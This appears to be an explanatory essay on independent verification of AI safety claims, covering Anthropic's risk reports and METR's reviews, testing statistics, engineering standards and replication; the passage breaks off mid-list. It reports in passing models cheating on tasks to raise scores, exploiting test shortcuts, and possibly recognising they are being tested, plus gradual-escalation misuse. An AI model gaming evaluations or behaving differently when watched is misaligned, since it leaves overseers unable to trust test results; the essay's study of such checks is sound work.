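# Independent verification of AI safety claims, and why higher stakes call for more of it

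## What an AI safety claim is and who can check it

An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system, used under specified conditions, will not cause a specified harm more often than a specified rate. Few published claims include all of these parts, and developers often give a grade such as "low" instead of the rate an engineer would expect. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make safety claims when they decide to train, use or release their most capable models, and they produce and hold most of the evidence. Independent verification means having a claim examined by people who did not make it and do not gain from its acceptance.

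In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development as low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. The factor of two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and when automation plausibly explains the change.

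Readers outside the company can confirm little of this. They can look for gaps in the published argument and try the models Anthropic sells, but they cannot measure the pace of work inside the company, run the unreleased models its staff use, or read the passages it removed before publication.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, saw more, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but also thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), quoted METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since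 October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval extends well to either side of 2, so this measurement alone cannot show whether the company was above or below that line.

METR's work gives the public a second opinion from people with less at stake than Anthropic, but the public lacks the evidence to form its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers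 how to go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. That same week, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### The documents in which claims appear

When a developer releases a model, it reports its tests of the model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, their biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and the safeguards to reduce harm. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators say that details of how a developer reached its results can be scant.

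A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risk its models pose and its reasons for accepting that risk. Anthropic's August report can cover several models at once, including unreleased ones. It presents the company's argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and then lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

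A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's numbered claims come close to that form.

### Capability, safety and practice

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do something. OpenAI made one when it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Anthropic made another in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, where it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon.

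A safety claim is about a system as used under particular conditions. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model in two configurations. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users direct access to Mythos, with looser safeguards. A finding about the knowledge in the underlying model applies to both, but a finding that the product refuses dangerous requests may be true of Fable and false of Mythos.

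Other claims concern what the company does, such as following its own safety policy, monitoring internal use of its models, or keeping its filters running. Checking most of these requires records and interviews, and questioning a model is a poor way to do it. Such a claim can also be false without anyone lying. According to a commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests and answers) that it had not noticed earlier, and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, the company could have said in good faith that the filters were fully in place, and it would have been wrong.

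A developer's conclusion that a model is safe to release usually combines several kinds of claim. It may rest on a judgement that the model cannot do the most harmful things, on tests of the safeguards against the harm it can do, and on a promise that staff will keep those safeguards running.

### What testing can and cannot prove

One success is enough to prove that a model has a capability. For example, a model that breaks into a well-defended test network once is able to do so, however many other attempts fail. A safety claim, by contrast, covers every case within its conditions, including those nobody has tried. Testers can refute it with one bad case, or a handful if the claim allows some rate of failure, but no finite number of good cases can prove it outright.

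Tests that find no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials, drawn from the conditions of use, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

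Even this modest guarantee depends on the trials resembling real use, and in misuse they often do not. An attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it, rather than drawing requests at random. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In the same post, which Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company noted that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. A test made of single messages puts no bound on such failures.

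The nonprofit SecureBio tests what AI models can do in biology. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether the model will help evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. With OpenAI's external filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the first variant of the new model refused only 2.1% of them. That result refuted any claim that the model by itself reliably declines this work. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. This is good news, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the bad result did, because it only bounds the failure rate on requests like those in the test. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused every request, so the first variant's failure did not refute a claim that the product as sold refuses such requests.

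A test can also make a model look safer than it is. In SecureBio's evaluation, a variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same task, but a tester with access only to the public product would have seen only refusals and learned nothing about what the model can do. Testing therefore depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. A model's failure at a dangerous task shows an absence of danger only if the elicitation was good enough, and outsiders can rarely judge whether it was. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers elicit too little, and so underestimate their models, and that they publish too little for anyone else to tell by how much.

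Some statements sound like capability claims but need the same caution as safety claims. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the company's next weapons threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. This judgment covers every way of using the model, and Anthropic held it "with some uncertainty". It is also hard to refute unless the developer says in advance which result would count against it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that the successor model had not reached the threshold either, but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered it.

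### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the developer tests its own system and judges the results. Much of the testing still happens this way, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The August Risk Report includes a review by Claude of one of the report's risk assessments, but this is still self-assessment because Anthropic makes Claude.

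Other checks come from a party that the developer hires or invites. METR and SecureBio worked this way, and so will embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. An invited checker can see models before release, when its findings can still change the product. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported the missing refusals within days and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. But the developer has a say in who comes in, for how long and, in METR's case, what the public may read.

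Checkers that the developer does not choose can work without its invitation. New York State started such a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. Gray Swan, a testing company, says that it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. Its testers measured how often models cheat on a task to get a high score, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a wide range is useful to buyers, but the results do not cover the models that companies use only internally, which were the subject of the dispute over Anthropic's pace.

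### Reproduction, replication and review of reasoning

Checkers also differ in whether they try to reproduce a result or replicate it. The usual definitions come from *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. Reproducing a result means getting the same result from the same data, methods and code, while replicating it means getting a consistent result on the same question from different data. Scientists generally expect a computation to come out the same when they have the original data and code, but a failure to replicate is harder to interpret and occasionally leads to a discovery, according to the National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019).

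To reproduce an AI test, an outsider needs the same model, questions and harness (the software around the model, including its tools, memory and budget). Tang (2026) argues in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot currently do this, even when the testing tools are open source, because they cannot confirm that the developer tested the same system or that the transcript is complete. Tang observes that makers of proprietary operating systems normally give each component a hash value, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and that AI developers have no such norm.

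Replication relies less on the developer. SecureBio chose its own methods and ran its own tests, so its results are useful evidence even if OpenAI's tests had a flaw that OpenAI missed.

Many safety claims, though, cannot be checked by experiment, such as a forecast that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe. An outsider can still review the reasoning and judge whether the conclusion follows from the visible evidence. METR did this with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, in which the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers wrote that they did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Such a verdict does not settle whether the conclusion is true, but it can still have an effect. METR (2026) published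 an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

### Where the views part

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about which checks to ask for. Tang wants tests that the public can replay. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose auditors with deep access to non-public information, working at graded levels of assurance. People also disagree about whether outside checks should be compulsory. Six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators will lack bargaining power until the law requires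 their work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns both sides that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people. A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, doubts that current evaluations, whoever runs them, can strongly support a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous tendencies. Much of the disagreement is about whether a check can establish safety at all, whether outsiders find what developers miss, how much access they need to do so, and whether they can stay independent of the companies that grant it.

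## Why higher stakes call for stronger checks

Anyone who releases an AI system relying on a safety claim risks the claim being false. How much risk is acceptable depends on how much there is to gain if the claim is true and to lose if it is false. A short calculation shows why evidence that is good enough for a minor product can be far too weak for a dangerous one.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false (a different quantity from the failure rate of the system), *B* the benefit of acting on the claim when it is true, and *L* the loss from acting on it when it is false. Holding back brings nothing. Acting without any check therefore pays on average only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which rearranges to:

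*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If *B* is 1, *L* is the loss as a multiple of the benefit. When *L* is 10, acting is beneficial on average if *p* is below 1/11, or 9.1%. That limit drops to 1.0% when *L* is 100 and 0.1% when *L* is 1,000. Acting on a claim with a 5% chance of being false gains 0.45 on average when *L* is 10, but loses about 4 when *L* is 100, even though the evidence is the same. These numbers, and those derived from them below, are illustrative and not estimates for any real AI system.

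### What a check has to catch

A check helps by stopping some of the false claims. Let *s* be the share of false claims that it catches and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly fails. If people act only on claims that pass, acting pays when:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* > *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

With *p* and *f* both at 5%, the table shows how good the check must be.

| Loss *L* (benefit = 1) | Highest *p* at which acting unchecked pays | Share of false claims a check must catch when *p* = 5% |
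|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | none, since acting unchecked already pays |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 98% |

At *L* = 100 the check can miss up to 18 of every 100 false claims, but at *L* = 1,000 it can miss fewer than two. A pass from a check with *s* = 80% lowers the chance that the claim is false from 5% to about 1.1%, by the same arithmetic that statisticians use to estimate how many published scientific findings are false. The result is still just above the 1.0% limit for *L* = 100.

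At low stakes, a check can do more harm than good. When acting without a check is already worthwhile, adding one gains *psL* by preventing losses and subtracts (1 − *p*)*fB* by blocking good products. At *L* = 10, a check with *s* = 80% is worth about 0.35. At *L* = 1, its value is slightly negative even if it is free, because the good products it blocks are worth more than the failures it prevents. The argument therefore supports strong checks on dangerous systems, but not checking everything.

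### Why errors must be independent

Suppose the best available check catches 80% of false claims. One such check is not enough at *L* = 100, where the requirement is 82%. A second check of the same quality, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, catches 80% of the false claims that got through, so the pair catches 96%. Even after accounting for the extra true claims that the second check wrongly fails, acting on a double pass gains about 0.66 on average. But if the second check misses exactly the claims that the first one missed, the pair still catches only 80%, and the second check adds expense and confidence but no safety.

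Real pairs of checks usually fall between these extremes. At *L* = 100, a second check would be enough if it caught about one in seven of the false claims the first missed. At *L* = 1,000, it would have to catch about 91% of them. Two fully independent 80% checks would not meet that standard, but three would. As the possible loss grows, the argument for acting depends more on the assumption that the checks do not fail together.

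Software engineers have tested that assumption. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined a design in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system compares their outputs so that no single faulty version can cause a system failure. In their example, each of three versions fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be as high as about one in a hundred.

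In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. Later experiments had similar results. Butler and Finelli point out that teams can work independently without making independent errors. People who start from the same specification may well misread it in the same places.

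A good record is also weak evidence that errors are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. An engineer who tested the system for a hundred years would probably see no joint failure, and might reasonably conclude that the versions are independent. The engineer would then rate the system about 300 times safer than it is.

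The same problem arises with AI evaluators, even those with nothing to gain from a favourable result. If an outside evaluator runs the developer's benchmark in the developer's harness, a flaw in either can distort both sets of results. A model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested may pass both the developer's tests and the outsider's. METR's reviewers could draw their own conclusions from the internal data that Anthropic gave them, but an error in that data could mislead them as well as Anthropic. Commercial pressure can also produce shared errors, since auditors who depend on developers for work may all be lenient in the same way.

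### The cost of showing that failures are rare

Most safety claims are about failure rates, unlike the true-or-false claims discussed so far, and rarer failures take more testing to rule out. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a thousand uses therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about three million. Raising the confidence level to 99% only changes the 3 to 4.6, so nearly all of the testing burden comes from the rate.

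The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how often the product is used. If a product answers 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million, it fails a hundred times a day. That may be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a working recipe for a weapon.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. They calculated how many failure-free miles the cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers in the United States. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

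- For reported crashes, which happen 190 times per 100 million miles, the cars would need 1.6 million miles, or about a month.
- For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, they would need 3.9 million miles, or about two months.
- For deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, they would need 275 million miles, or 12.5 years.

Death is the worst outcome and the rarest, so it takes the longest to test for. The figures above are also the most favourable, because they assume that the cars never fail. The fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, over about 400 years, to estimate the death rate to within 20%. It would need about 11 billion miles and 500 years to show that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock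 concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale.

The numbers are worse for software that controls aircraft or reactors. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, though budgets rarely allow more than ten. Repairing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward does not make testing practical either. For one program with known fault data, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that the options were to accept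 a lower standard of reliability or to give up measuring it by experiment, and found neither appealing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

AI developers can run repeated trials more easily than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once, and a short exchange with a chatbot costs far less than an hour of flight. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible when a system gets few inputs in use and engineers can run it quickly. They calculated that a system that gets one input a month needs about 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A large developer can likewise run three million short prompts. But someone also has to judge whether each answer was safe, which can take longer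 than producing it, and an AI agent's hours-long task is much more expensive to repeat. Extra trials also don't help if the prompts are unlike what real users and attackers will send.

### How engineers match independence to the stakes

Where testing cannot confirm the required failure rate, safety engineers also rely on rules about how people build a system and who reviews their work. Two widely used standards call for reviewers to be more independent as the consequences of failure get worse.

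IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when pressure rises too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998. The IEC (1997) text sets out who should carry out the safety assessment, depending on how bad a failure would be.

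| Typical consequence of failure | Minimum independence that IEC highly recommends |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| Several deaths | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

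These are strong recommendations, and a company that chooses less independence should record its reasons. An "independent organisation" can also be the company's own staff, if they are skilled in risk assessment and have management and resources separate from those of the people responsible for the main development. A large AI developer could claim to meet that condition with an internal safety team, although the team's employer would still gain from a favourable result.

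DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It assigns software to levels according to what would happen if it failed, and each level has a list of objectives that the developer must meet. Some must be met "with independence", which means that someone other than the person who developed an item, possibly a colleague, verifies it. The following counts come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a vendor in the field.

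| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

The limit on the failure rate tightens from one in 100,000 at level C to one in a billion at level A. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but 25 more objectives require independence. The added rigour comes mostly from having a second person verify work that level C developers already do.

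An independent assessment can be fairly small. In a teaching chapter on IEC 61508 for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen describes assessments in which one or two people, often from an outside company, prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site. They check a selection of the main documents and interview staff. In the process industries, one assessment is required before the safety system starts operating, and others follow at intervals, for example every five years.

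The tables in these standards record what engineers have agreed is prudent. They do not contain measurements of how many more faults an outside organisation finds than an inside one, so they cannot supply a value for *s*. Nor can engineers simply apply IEC 61508 to a language model, since Lundteigen writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit the use of AI. Training data replaces an explicit specification, engineers cannot review the resulting system as they would ordinary code, and its behaviour is harder to predict. IEC and ISO, another international standards body, are working on a standard that would allow some ways of using AI. Under IEC 61508, novelty, complexity and a lack of experience with similar designs push an assessment towards more independence, and the most capable AI models meet all three conditions.

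### Who bears the loss

In the break-even rule, *L* covers the harm to everyone, but a developer that decides alone has a reason to count only the part it bears itself. Suppose a false claim would cause a loss of 100, of which 10 falls on the developer through fines, damages and lost customers, and 90 falls on other people. Suppose also that the developer keeps the whole benefit. Its own limit for *p* is then 9.1%, while the limit for society as a whole is 1.0%. If *p* is 5%, releasing the system unchecked gives the developer an average gain and society an average loss of about 4.

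The gap also affects how much the developer will pay for a check. A check that catches 90% of false claims is worth about 0.40 to the developer and 4.45 to society. If it costs 1, the developer saves money by skipping it, although society would get back more than four times the price. This can happen even when everyone is careful and honest and calculates their own costs and benefits correctly.

Butler and Finelli explain that statisticians call rejecting a good system the "producer's risk" and accepting a bad one the "consumer's risk". In the notation used here, these are *f* and 1 − *s*. A developer bears most of the loss from a wrongful fail but only part of the loss from a wrongful pass, so a developer that can choose its checker has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

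The gap depends on the benefits as well as the losses. If a medical AI system saves many lives and its developer collects only a tenth of the value, the developer undercounts *B* as well as *L*, and the two errors can cancel out. The developer takes too much risk when it keeps a larger share of the gain than of the loss. This is most likely with very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and any loss beyond that falls on others. Liability law, compulsory insurance, concern for reputation and the conscience of staff all narrow the gap. Competition widens it, because a developer that waits for a check may lose customers to a rival and counts this as a full loss, even though the customers still get a product.

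### Unknown odds, unlimited losses and the price of checking

For the most capable AI systems, nobody has a long record of past claims from which to estimate *p*, and people disagree widely about *L*. This makes the rule hard to apply exactly, but a range is sometimes enough to decide. If *L* is between 100 and 10,000, the limit on *p* is between 1% and 0.01%, so a developer that cannot bring *p* below 1% should not act at any *L* in that range. Doubt about *p* also tends to raise it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the chance of a false claim is 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that the tests contain a serious mistake, which would make the chance of a false claim 20%. The average is about 2.1%, which is too high to act on even at *L* = 100, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Checking for such mistakes can therefore be worth more than repeating the original tests.

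Safety engineers handle unreliable estimates in a similar way. Under IEC 61508, designers calculate the probability that a safety function will fail, but they must also meet minimum requirements for backup hardware. Lundteigen compares these requirements to "brake pads" that limit trust in the calculation, because optimistic failure data can make a weak design look sound.

The objection is harder to answer for *s*, because no one knows what share of false safety claims any AI evaluator catches, and anyone can reach the conclusion they want by choosing a convenient value. The rule still gives good grounds for stronger checks on claims about greater harms, but this uncertainty makes it a poor basis for writing a particular number into law.

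If the loss *L* is a million times the benefit, *p* has to be below about one in a million, and no check available today could show that it is. If *L* is unlimited, any chance of error is too much, and the rule seems to forbid everything.

Part of the answer is that waiting can also cause harm, which the simple version of the rule leaves out. About 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Kalra and Paddock warned that wrongly rejecting a safer technology would needlessly prolong the risks from human drivers. If waiting causes harm, avoiding that harm belongs in *B*, which raises the limit on *p*. Developers can make a similar argument that their rivals might release an equally dangerous system anyway, so one company's restraint would prevent little of the loss. But every company can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, the loss is as likely as if none of them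 had taken that loss into account.

People can also reduce *L* more than *B*. Anthropic's extra safeguards on Fable are an attempt at this, and if they work well, most users should lose little. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. A pilot with 1% of the users reduces benefit and loss in the same proportion, so it does not relax the limit by itself, but it lets people learn from small failures and stop before larger ones. This does not help when a single failure could cause irreversible harm.

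If none of these measures brings the risk low enough, the rule implies that nobody should act, and for some systems that may be right. But it is dangerous to apply the rule to losses that nobody has explained, because someone can imagine an unlimited catastrophe following from almost any decision. A very large *L* should therefore come with an explanation of how the harm would happen, so that a checker can examine it.

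Checks also cost money and take time. At *L* = 10, the 80% check from the earlier example is worth about 0.35, so it isn't worth doing if the combined loss from fees and delay is greater than that. At *L* = 100, two independent checks are still worth having even if the delay destroys three-quarters of the benefit, because without them there is no safe way to get any of it. SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks from first access to final report. A delay of that length would have to be extremely damaging to outweigh a serious chance of a large loss.

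Secrecy is the more awkward problem, because the need for it can grow with the stakes. A checker may need details that show how to get dangerous help from a model or, as Sam McCandlish argued in defence of Anthropic's redactions, how to speed up AI research. If such details leak, the check itself adds to the danger. Every additional checker is another possible source of a leak, so the three independent checks needed in the example at *L* = 1,000 triple the opportunities for one. A developer can lower that risk by vetting a few checkers and having them work on its own systems, but checkers who share tools and data are more likely to miss the same things.

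## The case for checks that any outsider can repeat

Letting anyone repeat a safety test is one way to keep checkers from sharing the developer's mistakes. The developer publishes how it tested its model, and people it did not choose run the test again, bringing their own expertise and doubts. On this view, people should trust a safety claim when others with no stake in it can repeat the test and get a consistent result.

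*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues for this kind of openness for AI systems that are already on the market. It calls companies' reports on their internal red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, "largely irreproducible". It also criticises testing by invitation, because a company can favour researchers who share its outlook. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the blog Freedom to Tinker.

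### Why science came to insist on repetition

A published result may not hold up when other researchers repeat the study. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), volunteers repeated 100 published studies from three psychology journals. They used the original materials when they could get them, and designs with a high chance of detecting a real effect. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no effect, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197, and the Open Science Collaboration judged that 39% of the effects had replicated.

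If the original effects had been as large as reported, most of these replications should have found them. A single failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the second study can also err or differ in some way that matters. The average effect halved, as one would expect if journals had mostly accepted studies whose results happened to come out large. The researchers who ran the project did not think it discredited their field, and in a passage quoted by The Psychologist they described it as "science behaving as it should".

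Ten years earlier, John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) had explained how a scientific literature can fill up with false findings. Let *R* be the number of true hypotheses that researchers test for every false one, α the chance that a study finds an effect that does not exist, and β the chance that it misses a real one. The share of positive findings that are true is then:

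(1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α)

Suppose that one hypothesis in five is true, so *R* is 0.25, and that α is 5% and β is 20%. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 200 are true, and researchers detect 160 of them. The other 800 are false, and 40 of those produce a positive result by chance. So 160 of the 200 positive results, or 80%, are true.

Ioannidis then added bias. He used *u* for the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive, for example because they tried several analyses and published the one that worked. Dividing the entries in his table of outcomes, which Ioannidis (2022) reprinted in *Correction* to restore a missing pair of parentheses, gives:

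(1 − β + *u*β)*R* / ((1 − β + *u*β)*R* + α + *u*(1 − α))

When *u* is 0.3, the share of positive findings that are true drops from 80% to 39%. The table also shows what happens if a second team repeats every positive study and keeps only the findings that replicate.

| Situation | Positive findings from 200 true hypotheses | Positive findings from 800 false hypotheses | Share of findings that are true |
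|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Bias of 0.3 | 172 | 268 | 39% |
| Bias of 0.3, then a replication with the same bias | 148 | 90 | 62% |
| Bias of 0.3, then an unbiased replication | 138 | 13 | 91% |

One unbiased repetition more than makes up for the damage, while a repetition by people with the same bias makes up for only part of it. Bigger studies are no substitute, because even if α and β both fell to zero, the share of true findings would still be only *R*/(*R* + *u*), which is 45% here. In an example from genetics, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

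Ioannidis's formula cannot prove the claim in his title, that most published research findings are false. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (2007), Goodman and Greenland agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular, because the model itself sharply limits how much evidence any study can provide. In his *Author's Reply*, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that the share of true findings in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of research. That share depends on *R* and *u*, and nobody has good estimates of either for AI safety tests. The formula is still useful for those tests because it shows which practices make a published result less informative.

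### When a developer chooses which tests to report

A pass is the finding that helps a safety report's author. In the previous section's example, the test catches 80% of false claims and wrongly fails 5% of true ones. A pass on that test lowered the chance that the claim was false from 5% to about 1.1%.

Now suppose the developer runs five such tests, with unrelated errors, and publishes only one passing result. An unsafe model passes at least one of the five 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and a safe model almost always does. The published pass therefore leaves a 3.4% chance that the claim is false, and the reader has learned rather little. If the developer had committed to publishing all five results and the model had passed every test, that chance would be about 0.002%. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran cannot judge how strong the published evidence is.

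This can happen without dishonesty. Engineers who get an alarming result may suspect the test is broken, fix it and run it again. If they inspect reassuring results less closely, they remove more of the errors that make a model look dangerous than of those that make it look safe.

Companies in other industries have deliberately selected their safety evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. It also describes AI companies that tried several variants of a model to get a good score on a general benchmark, and reports that covered only models with safeguards on, which look less dangerous than they would if someone got around the safeguards. The AI examples show that selection happens, but not how often it has changed a decision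 about safety.

### What carries over to AI

Scientists guard against selection by fixing the procedure before they see the data, a practice called preregistration. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, recommended preregistration for AI tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published by the network, describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and drafts of the report before evaluators set up the model for testing.

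The network also tells evaluators to divide the test questions into sets. They should explore with a handful of questions, improve their prompts and settings on about 70% to 80% of the rest, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen for the final score. Otherwise they may adjust the method until it suits those questions, and the score will be a poor guide to performance on new ones. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

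This guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, of AI agents that carry out long tasks, or of how a model tends to behave, and many of the most important safety claims rest on these tests. It also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. That is a good way to find a broken setup, but an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the results disagree will end up agreeing with the developer too often.

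Disclosing the setup matters because the same model can get very different scores. Three examples:

- **Scoring.** METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recounts that GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and when METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
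- **Budget.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, let models attack simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget.
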